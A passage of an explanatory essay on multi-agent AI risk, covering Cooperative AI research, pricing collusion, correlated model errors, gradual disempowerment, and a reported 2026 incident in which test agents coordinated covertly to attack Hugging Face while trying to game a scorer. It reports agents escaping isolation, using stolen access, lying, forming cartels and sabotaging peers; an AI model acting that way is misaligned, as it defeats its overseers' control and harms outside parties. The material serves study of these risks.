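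OpenAI also wants shared standards, and complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In the repeated version of the two-firm game, firms can't keep each other careful without that knowledge. Evaluators working inside the companies could provide it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let them in. Mowshowitz writes that neither has yet given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

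## Failures between AI systems that each work as intended

In the two-firm game, an obedient AI adviser would correctly tell each owner to drop human review, and both owners would end up poorer, but the owners would still make that choice themselves. The Cooperative AI researchers ask what happens when AI systems bargain, make promises and compete on behalf of different people. They argue that these interactions can go badly even when every system does exactly what its user wants.

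*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination problems. In a vertical problem, one person is clearly in charge and the task is to make a machine do what that person intends. Alignment research mostly addresses vertical problems. A horizontal problem involves several people whose wishes all count, and it remains even when each machine obeys its own user.

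Dafoe and his co-authors list four things that help with horizontal problems: understanding the other side, communicating with it, making credible commitments, and having institutions such as norms and courts. One of their examples is a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car can safely make room for it only if the first car can commit to moving along rather than staying in the second car's lane.

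### Two loyal delegates and a missed sale

A simple sale shows how loyal systems can fail each other. A seller's cost of supplying an item and a buyer's value for it each lie between 0 and 100 dollars. Every figure is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Both hand the bargaining to perfectly loyal AI delegates, who submit sealed bids at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed this kind of bargaining between people.

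An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on while the other keeps to its own. This game has one in which bids rise in a straight line with the private figures. If $v$ is the buyer's value and $c$ is the seller's cost, the bids are

$$\text{buyer's bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + 8\tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{seller's bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + 25$$

Suppose the item is worth $70 to the buyer and costs the seller $50. A sale would create $20 of gain for them to share. But the buyer's delegate bids $55 and the seller's delegate asks for $58.33, so there is no sale.

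The buyer's delegate could have bid the full 70, but the buyer would have gained less on average. Against a seller who follows the formula, a bid of 70 succeeds 67.5% of the time at an average price of 58.75, for an expected gain of about 7.60 dollars. A bid of 55 succeeds only 45% of the time, but at an average price of 47.50, for an expected gain of about 10.10 dollars. A more loyal or more intelligent delegate would therefore still bid 55.

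The two bids meet only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. A sale is worthwhile in half of all cases, but the gap is this large in only $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.75^2 = 9/32$ of all cases, so 7/16 of the worthwhile sales fail. These are the sales with the least to gain, so the average gain falls by only 5/32, or about 16%, from 16.67 dollars to 14.06.

Changing the bidding rule wouldn't solve this. The game has other equilibria, but the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no rule does better on average in this example, as long as both sides take part willingly and nobody subsidises them. If each delegate could prove its true figure to the other, they could agree on 60 dollars straight away. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems may be able to do this more easily than people, because they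 consist of code that others could in principle inspect. It also cites work showing that agents who can reveal private information on conditions, with a guarantee that it won't be used against them, can reach efficient deals that they otherwise couldn't.

A 16% loss isn't a catastrophe, and a buyer and seller who fail to make a deal both keep what they brought. The danger depends on what happens when there is no deal.

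### When the alternative to a deal is a fight

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is about how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation, including conflict, among AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Jesse Clifton wrote it while at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He notes that such failures can also happen between people who use narrow but powerful AI tools, so they don't require AI agents with grand plans of their own. The point would also apply to a world of AI services like Drexler's.

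Clifton starts from the political scientist James Fearon's question of why rational states fight when war costs both of them something. Fearon gave three answers:

- the states can't trust each other to keep to a settlement;
- each has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff;
- they can't divide what they are fighting over.

Clifton finds the third answer the weakest. Two states that want the same indivisible territory could run a war simulator that both trust and give the territory to the simulated winner. Each would have the same chance of getting it as in a real war, without the death and destruction.

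Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute land worth 100. Each army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its own government knows which. A strong army beats a weak one 90% of the time, and equal armies win half the time each, so a strong state expects to win 70% of the time. If war costs each side 10, a strong state will accept no less than 60. Offering more to states that say they are strong doesn't work, because weak states would say it too. A settlement sure to keep the peace would have to give each state 60, but there is only 100 to share. If war costs each side 25, a strong state will accept 45, and an even split keeps the peace.

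Clifton cites a general result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. In their model, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. AI could therefore make war more likely by making it less costly, for example by replacing soldiers with machines, even if those machines obeyed orders perfectly.

AI could also change how well the parties keep their word. Clifton describes a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in which two players of a prisoner's dilemma act through programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players use it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. Two AI-run firms could in principle use the same method to keep human review, but their programs would have to match exactly, and each firm would need to know that the code it reads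 controls the other firm's behaviour.

AI systems that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other can still steer, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, could race to commit themselves to threats in the same way. A more careful agent would commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side refused a particular split of the prize. Two agents that both insisted on an even split would be safe, but disaster might still follow if one insisted on an even split and the other on 60 percent for itself.

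Clifton admits that this research could do harm, because a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective. Clifton also considers whether the problem could be avoided altogether if one actor dominated the world, since conflict would then be less likely, at least once that actor had won. This is only a first impression, because scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest.

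### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, has a wider scope. According to GovAI, Dafoe's paper inspired the foundation's work.

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This leaves out the ordinary alignment problem, though they don't consider it less important. Their scope would include several chatbots that repeat one another's mistake until it looks like settled knowledge, but not a medical chatbot that gives bad advice.

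They sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two self-driving cars make way for an ambulance, but one pulls left and the other right |
| Conflict | Partly shared, partly opposed | Yes | Assistants book a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later |
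| Collusion | Usually partly shared, partly opposed | No | Rival petrol stations' pricing programs learn to keep prices high |

There is no entry for cases where people want agents with completely opposed goals to cooperate, because one agent can gain only what the other loses.

Miscoordination should become rarer as AI systems improve, since agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead each other and can usually communicate. Hammond and colleagues still expect it when agents have no time to do so, as on a road. They also tested language models trained on two countries' driving customs and found that the models often failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles.

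Conflict and collusion may get worse as AI improves, because the agents then have reasons to act against what people want. More capable restaurant assistants would book more tables more quickly, which would serve each assistant's user well but leave no tables for other diners.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-interest situation in which somebody could have done better without anybody doing worse. This definition puts the missed sale, the two-firm game and a nuclear war in the same category. It is useful for showing that they share a structure, but it does not measure how bad a failure is. Finding many conflicts between AI agents would therefore be weak evidence of catastrophic risk unless some had high stakes.

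Many AI safety methods set one AI system to check another, which works only if the two don't collude against the people relying on the check. Drexler thinks developers can prevent such collusion, but Hammond and colleagues reply that hardly anyone has tested how well these methods resist it. Preventing collusion is in some tension with Dafoe's programme, because skills that help AI systems reach agreements for their users could also help them agree on things their users would oppose. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and coercion among the possible downsides of their own research.

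### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven factors that make these failures more likely, largely regardless of the agents' goals. They say the factors overlap and the list may be incomplete.

The missed sale is an example of information asymmetry, in which one agent knows something that another doesn't. Better reasoning doesn't remove it, because each side has a reason to keep its knowledge private. Agents may also deceive one another on their users' behalf.

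Network effects come from the way agents are connected. An agent can do well in every test on its own and still cause harm in a chain. If each agent passes on 98% of the facts correctly, about 82% are still correct after ten agents. Agents with a shared origin can also fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss one bad decision in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same decision once in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they all miss the same one in ten. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to depend on a few models, because only well-funded developers can build the most advanced ones.

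Selection pressures determine which traits agents end up with. Hendrycks wrote mainly about firms choosing among AI systems, and Hammond and colleagues add the effects of training agents in competition with one another. If an agent is scored on its lead over a rival, it improves its score by losing 1 point to make the rival lose 3, so it can learn to be spiteful. Training on human writing may also pass on human habits, such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. The rule excluding single-agent risks is harder to apply here, since a system can also learn to deceive people without any other agent involved.

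Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep reacting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon ended up offering a biology textbook for 24 million dollars. In an invented example, one program always charges 30% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1% less than the first. Each rule looks harmless by itself, but together they raise the price by almost 29% each round, so a 50-dollar book passes a million dollars after about forty rounds.

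Agents that can't make believable promises miss good deals, but the ability to make such promises also lets agents make believable threats. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. People would have had little chance to stop it, which made it a deterrent but also meant that a false alarm could have been disastrous.

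Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Separate AI systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and make new chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound. This is a problem for Drexler, whose safety argument relies partly on each service having a limited job. Emergent agency is also the factor with the least evidence. Hammond and colleagues say it is the only one for which they have no case study, and that they know of no obviously risky example involving advanced AI agents.

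The seventh factor, multi-agent security, adds deliberate attacks. An attacker can divide a harmful job between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that accepts them, or give one agent malicious instructions that it passes on to others. Researchers had demonstrated both kinds of attack by the time of the report. Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests of leading models that covered more than one system at a time, and tests of a single system could miss both kinds.

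The factors show many ways in which groups of agents can fail, but not how often they will fail or how much this adds to the total risk. Hammond and colleagues also say they leave out almost all the benefits of having many AI systems, such as wider access to AI and new ways of making individual systems safer. The excluded risks and benefits could be larger than anything on their list. Their report therefore strongly supports the claim that single-system safety work leaves something out, but gives little support to any claim about what share of catastrophic risk comes from multi-agent failures.

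### Why they think the field has studied this too little

Hammond and colleagues write that researchers have "systematically underappreciated and understudied" these risks for two main reasons. Advanced multi-agent systems were rare, and the ones that existed mostly ran in controlled places such as automated warehouses. Researchers also hadn't yet solved the simpler problem of making a single advanced agent safe.

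The first reason was already weakening when they gave it, and it has weakened a lot since. Companies now run large numbers of agents, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company. The second reason is more like a defence of the field's priorities. If people can't make one system do what they want, better bargaining between such systems may not help them much. But companies are deploying many agents together before researchers have solved the problem of controlling one, so working strictly in that order could leave the problems between systems until too late.

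Dafoe and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that AI researchers chose games that were easy to analyse. In chess, Go and two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have convenient mathematical properties but offer no chance to learn cooperation. They are also unusual, since the overwhelming majority of the 144 simple two-player games in a standard classification involve some common interest.

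They also counted citations, using keywords to sort papers on multi-agent problems. About 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. That suggests a fairly modest bias towards games of conflict, since at least 85% of the citations even in machine learning were to other work. They call their keyword method a rough proxy.

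One objection is that other fields have studied these problems for decades. Economists worked out the bargaining example in 1983, and political scientists have written extensively about why states fail to make peace. Security researchers study attackers who combine many machines, and computer scientists have studied groups of interacting agents since at least the 1980s. The Cooperative AI researchers largely agree. Clifton lists economics, political theory, evolutionary biology and multi-agent systems among the fields that have long studied cooperation. Hammond and colleagues call private information a foundational topic in game theory and say that researchers have studied decentralised coordination for decades.

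They answer that this work doesn't yet fit advanced AI. Economists usually have firms or people in mind, which can't copy themselves or let others read their code. Until recently, most research on groups of learning agents dealt with pure cooperation or pure competition, not a mixture of the two. Methods for teaching agents to reward one another for cooperating had worked only in fairly simple settings, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues found that these methods had not really carried over to agents built on language models. They also found only a few studies of collusion among such agents. Later work has begun to address this, including *Colosseum* (2026), which is about auditing collusion in groups of agents meant to cooperate.

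The objection therefore succeeds against the broad claim that nobody has studied these failures, but it is much weaker against the narrower claim that few people had applied the existing knowledge to advanced AI agents by 2025. Dafoe and colleagues made roughly this narrower claim in 2020, when they said that Cooperative AI was "not the union of these existing areas" but a bet that useful conversations between them weren't happening. Critch similarly complained that people who think about AI catastrophe and people who think about group processes rarely overlap. If they are right, much of the work is adapting existing knowledge to AI agents, and a researcher who already knows auction theory or network security could contribute. But theory from other fields can't settle how language-model agents behave when they interact, so experiments are also needed.

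## What experiments and incidents with many AI agents show

A group of AI agents can fail simply because its members are bad at the task, which a test of one agent would have shown. An experiment supports the critics only if it reveals a failure that tests of single agents would miss or underestimate.

Hammond and colleagues included three small experiments in their 2025 report. In the driving experiment, models that had learned different countries' customs failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles. This comes closest to the standard, because either custom works among drivers who share it. In another experiment, models passed information along a chain, and falsehoods and bias spread with it. Testing one model might reveal the distortion but would understate how much builds up. In the last, agents attacked an overseer agent without being prompted to. This is a problem for safety methods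 in which one AI supervises others, although it can be discovered with just one agent and one overseer. Hammond and colleagues use the three experiments as illustrations and call for research on how well such tests match real deployments.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Researchers studied pricing programs well before language models. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could settle on prices above the competitive level (the level at which no seller gains by changing only its own price). The programs learned only from their own past profits, and nobody told them to cooperate.

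*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose in places with two competing stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A test of one program in isolation would have missed this effect. The paper also cites work by Brown and MacKay, which found that prices rose for all sellers even when only some adopted faster pricing technology, so sellers don't always have to use matching programs for prices to be high.

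Language models raise the question again because firms can give them a goal in plain words and let them choose the strategy. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues asked whether such agents reach high prices without being told to collude, and claimed to be the first to test this experimentally. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran nine models in markets with two and three sellers, and at least one model kept prices above the competitive level in both. Agents can also avoid competing without setting the same price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided several products among themselves, although they couldn't talk to one another.

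High prices may be harder to sustain outside the laboratory. Most studies cover two sellers, and both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion becomes harder with more sellers. Firms will also give their agents different instructions, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which agents that differ in patience struggle to keep prices up. Undercutting is profitable only for a seller that cares little enough about later profits, as in the repeated game between two firms over human review. With that game's payoffs, an agent that valued next year's profit at 90% of this year's would keep the price high, but a rival that valued it at 50% would undercut, and the high price would collapse.

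Newer models have done worse things than keep prices high. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a business competition between AI agents. Anthropic traced this to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. A test with several agents exposed the problem, but Anthropic could fix it by changing how it trained a single model.

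### Taking too much from a common pool

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, is the standard test of whether language models can share a resource. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it, five agents running on the same model repeatedly decide how much to take from a resource that regrows, such as the fish in a lake. In the original version, they also talk between rounds.

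*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules for a version without the talking. The pool holds up to 100 units, whatever remains after each harvest doubles, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. A run lasts at most 12 rounds. If five agents take 10 units each, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the agents can harvest 600 units over the run. If each takes 12, the pool is empty in the third round and they get only 160. Even if only one agent takes 12 and the others take 10, the pool is empty in the fifth round unless somebody cuts back.

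Most groups in the 2024 study failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of those failures to models that couldn't reason about the long-term effects of what they took. That is a weakness in each model, and a test with only one agent managing a lake might well have found it. Later work found that agents managed the resource better when researchers had them explicitly consider future consequences.

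Better models don't seem to solve the problem reliably, which suggests that poor foresight is only part of it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not consistently bring cooperation, and capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice. In a related test, agents could pay to punish others who contributed too little to a common fund. Reasoning models more often declined to pay for punishment and more often free-rode on others' contributions, which left the group and its members worse off.

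Of the laboratory results here, these best support the critics' claim, because they show that an agent that reasons well about its own costs can still make its group poorer. But GovSim gives every agent the same role and right to harvest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* adds a version where one agent may take everything that is left, which is closer to how power works in most organisations.

### Markets where the first offer wins

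*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI assistants shop for people and other agents sell to them. The assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and conditions, and almost never chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal without waiting to compare others. The order of businesses in search results affected the assistants' choices much less.

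A test of one assistant with three equally good offers would expose its habit of favoring the first one to arrive, but the effects on a market are harder to see that way. If sellers learn that the fastest reply wins, they have a reason to spend money on speed and less reason to improve the product or lower the price. In work cited in *Institutional AI*, platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shoppers, so consumers lost out even though nobody had made an agreement.

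Newer models from two companies also give the first offer too much weight. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports trading experiments in which the first offer influenced later ones on both sides of the market, even though traders on the opposite side had no need to respond to it. Otherwise the models traded differently. Agents on the larger Gemini model accepted prices that were on average about 50 cents short of what they were asking or bidding, while agents on the larger GPT model mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. Results from a market of one model are therefore a poor guide to a market of another, and an even worse guide to a market that mixes models.

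### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models already often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company, or with a similar design or size, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

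*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Dropping questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result.

This greatly reduces the value of a second opinion. If three forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of them is $r$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error (its average squared size, if they have no shared bias) by

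$$\frac{1+2r}{3}$$

The variance falls by about 53% with $r = 0.2$, as among people, but by only about 15% with $r = 0.77$, the average for these models. Newer models may be even more alike, since both 2025 studies found that similarity increased with ability.

None of these studies tests copies of one model, the case that worries critics most. Copies share all their training and differ only in their instructions, what they have seen and chance, so their mistakes are probably at least as alike as those of different models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the danger of such shared mistakes "monoculture collapse" and lists it among six main ways that an organisation's own groups of agents can fail.

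### Groups measured against single agents

Few experiments compare a group directly with its members, and the results are mixed. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. He also describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents worked on the same code with different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down and sometimes escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, and the conflict came from putting them together.

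Other results are less alarming. Anthropic found that a coordinated group of agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working independently, after adjusting for the amount of computation. Anderson suspects that coordination matters more in real attacks, where acting on many fronts at once gives defenders less time to respond. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the risk of bad ideas spreading from agent to agent is currently easy to reduce.

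A spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a clear example of harm that checks on single agents missed. A hacking group used Claude to split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it. But this was a case of misuse, because people chose the target and the goal, whereas no person chose the target in the July 2026 incident.

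### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

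Most of the agents had been stuck. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this search, and that its main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

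METR used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels could overlap:

- 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The agents were also mistaken about the test. They had found a way to produce the right answers but thought the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

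The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with it. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, and some began signing their messages after one accidentally impersonated another. They also passed on discoveries that didn't help their own tasks, and some agreed to risky experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the rest. METR saw no sign of agents living off others' work. In the common-fund experiments, by contrast, reasoning models contributed too little. Laboratory findings that agents are selfish may therefore be a poor guide to what they do when they think they face the same problem.

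METR often found agents noting that they were going beyond their task. One refused to join because the activity was malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. According to Gizmodo (2026), METR found no agent that had warned OpenAI's researchers.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed the questions with the company, which chose the dates to be covered and could remove confidential details, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report points out. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. The model made mistakes, some of which they noticed only later. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR couldn't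 rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the labels for motives, which METR had no time to check carefully.

### One faulty model or a failure of interaction

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident can therefore be seen as one misaligned model run many times. The misbehaviour also began before the agents were in contact. On 8 May, an agent in training that couldn't reach some files tried to break through its restrictions on its own, four days before another agent left a message asking others for help. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing of this kind, and that both became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to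 work.

OpenAI's later tests also fit this explanation. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software setup from its products, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds up, developers could prevent much of the danger by changing the conditions for each agent, without studying groups.

The argument that this was a failure of interaction rests on what the agents did once they were in contact. One found working login details and posted them, and the next day it found a way to attack Hugging Face through the company's own systems. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds more then joined the attack. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, although the group never achieved its goal of fooling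 the scorer during the period METR studied. Anderson points to an agent that decided to continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels.

Anderson accepts that peers made matters worse but doubts that they corrupted well-behaved agents. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may mostly have attracted agents ready to join in. He also thinks similar agents may have gone wrong together because they were in the same situation, without persuading one another. His caution carries some weight because his employer, the Cooperative AI Foundation, exists to work on multi-agent problems.

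METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% of them joined in. Peer pressure could explain this, but so could hundreds of near-identical agents reading the same news and drawing the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5, a model from a different developer, Anthropic, had also coordinated without permission, across separate test runs. That makes it less likely that the behaviour was peculiar to one faulty model, but both companies may train their models to cooperate in similar ways.

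The most likely explanation combines the two. If the agents had not been willing to cheat, there would have been little for the message board to spread. Without the board, the same agents would probably have made many separate attempts, most of which would have failed. Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that a single system could pose in essentially the same way, so by their rule the division of labour counts as a multi-agent risk but the cheating does not.

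The incident is much weaker evidence for the Cooperative AI researchers' worry about loyal agents that serve different people, because these agents all worked for one company and weren't doing what it wanted. But it supports the narrower complaint that developers watch single agents more closely than groups. On 27 June, after OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

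A direct experiment could better distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could give the same model the same impossible tasks and the same budget, with no message board in some runs, a board full of harmless messages in others, and the real messages in the rest. If agents broke into outside systems about equally often in all three conditions, the model itself would be the main cause. METR could not run this experiment on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it.

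## The argument that people lose influence step by step

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a loss of control in which AI systems may break no rules at all, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In their scenario, firms, officials and ordinary users hand over one task after another, usually for sensible reasons, and end up with little say over their own future. The full paper came out in January 2025. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented a shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It was a position paper, which defends a view instead of reporting experiments.

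They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape everybody's future. For now they give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over the labour and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
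4. Some systems already reward results that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If enough of them drift, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed and protect themselves.

Christiano had already described AI getting better at chasing bad measures, and Critch had described companies that no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues add a general explanation of why modern institutions have treated people fairly well, and their case depends heavily on whether that explanation is right.

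### Two kinds of influence

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses "alignment" for whole societies as well as for AI systems. Explicit alignment comes from what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, choosing what to buy, joining a union or going to court. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. A government that wants to shoot protesters has to find soldiers who will do it. A firm that wants to hide a dangerous product needs engineers and accountants who will keep quiet. A government that needs healthy, educated workers also has a reason to run schools and hospitals.

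Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This also weakens their case, since historians can't compare a society that needed people with one that didn't.

The two kinds of influence are also hard to separate. A strike works only if somebody needs the strikers' work, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend. An election result takes effect because officials and soldiers act on it. If AI replaced those officials and soldiers, people might keep the right to vote but have less influence through it.

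### Workers and customers

According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of US GDP goes to workers and about 70% is consumer spending. Most people get their money by working, and firms get much of theirs by selling to them. A firm that wants to grow therefore has to please its customers and keep its staff, whatever its owners think of them.

They call labour's share of income "remarkably stable", which is doubtful. According to Karabarbounis (2023), *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, it was at its lowest level since the Great Depression in 2022. The columnist Harold Meyerson cites a different series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which fell from 70% in 1947 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Much of the fall came before language models existed, so AI can't have caused that part. But AI would be speeding up an existing decline rather than disrupting a stable share.

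Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures besides price competition to push workers out. A firm can copy an AI system quickly, while hiring and training staff takes months or years, so money for expansion goes to AI first. Regulators move more slowly than firms. And once people expect automation, they invest less in human skills, the effect Carvalho described.

Wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, as Hanson argues, but workers would lose influence before that. Employees have some say in how a firm behaves when they can easily leave, but much less when the firm would like to replace them.

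Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* offers a reason to think that labour's share of income may not collapse. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that customers pay partly for human involvement. Concert audiences, for example, pay partly for human performers, so a robot that plays equally well is not a full substitute. Jobs like these could last indefinitely, but they depend on customers having money. If displaced workers sell only to one another, they just circulate the same small sum. Their share grows only if the owners of AI also buy from them, so it depends heavily on the owners' tastes.

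### Citizens and the state

A modern state needs its citizens to pay taxes, and it needs some of them to work as soldiers, police and clerks. AI could supply most of this revenue and labor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general strike stops half of all wages for a month. A state that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages loses 40% of that month's income. A state that gets 5% from taxes on wages, and the rest from AI companies, loses 2.5% and can wait for the strikers to give up. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented.

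Security forces matter for a similar reason. Some uprisings have succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd, and automated forces might not refuse. The change in law would be harder to notice because politicians would keep their formal authority. They could come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, then for drafting them, and eventually for finding out what the law is. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials may come to see human decision-making itself as inefficient or as a security risk.

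### Culture without human hosts

Ideas and customs have always needed people to invent them, believe them and pass them on. An ideology that leaves its followers unable to work or raise children tends to lose ground to others. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the paper, but he thinks it makes a great point that cultural change has so far stayed within limits that keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that those limits no longer hold once AI does the work.

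AI can also take part in culture more directly than a printing press or a television could, because it writes stories and songs and can be someone's friend or partner. Few people can match a companion that is always available and never tired. The company that runs it may profit from the time users spend with it, whether or not they benefit.

Davidson replies that people would still control demand as long as they remained much richer than AI systems. He admits that some content exploits people's weaknesses, but thinks the people it harms would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing. His argument seems right for harms that show up quickly and affect some people more than others, like gambling debts. It is less convincing if nearly everybody slowly loses friends or has fewer children, because there may be no obviously better-off group to copy.

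### A smaller share and a worse life

For each of these systems, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have less and less control over what happens. In the absolute case, they can't reliably meet their basic needs or protect themselves.

An invented example shows how relative disempowerment can become absolute. An economy produces 100 units a year, and people spend 70 of them. Later it produces 2,000, and people spend 140. Their spending has doubled, but their share has fallen from 70% to 7%. If every buyer puts the same fraction of its budget into land, people can now afford only a tenth as much land as before. They also get much less of anything else in fixed supply, though they have plenty of the goods machines can make more of. Whether they can still feed themselves depends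 on whether AI-run firms want little land or farms become ten times as productive.

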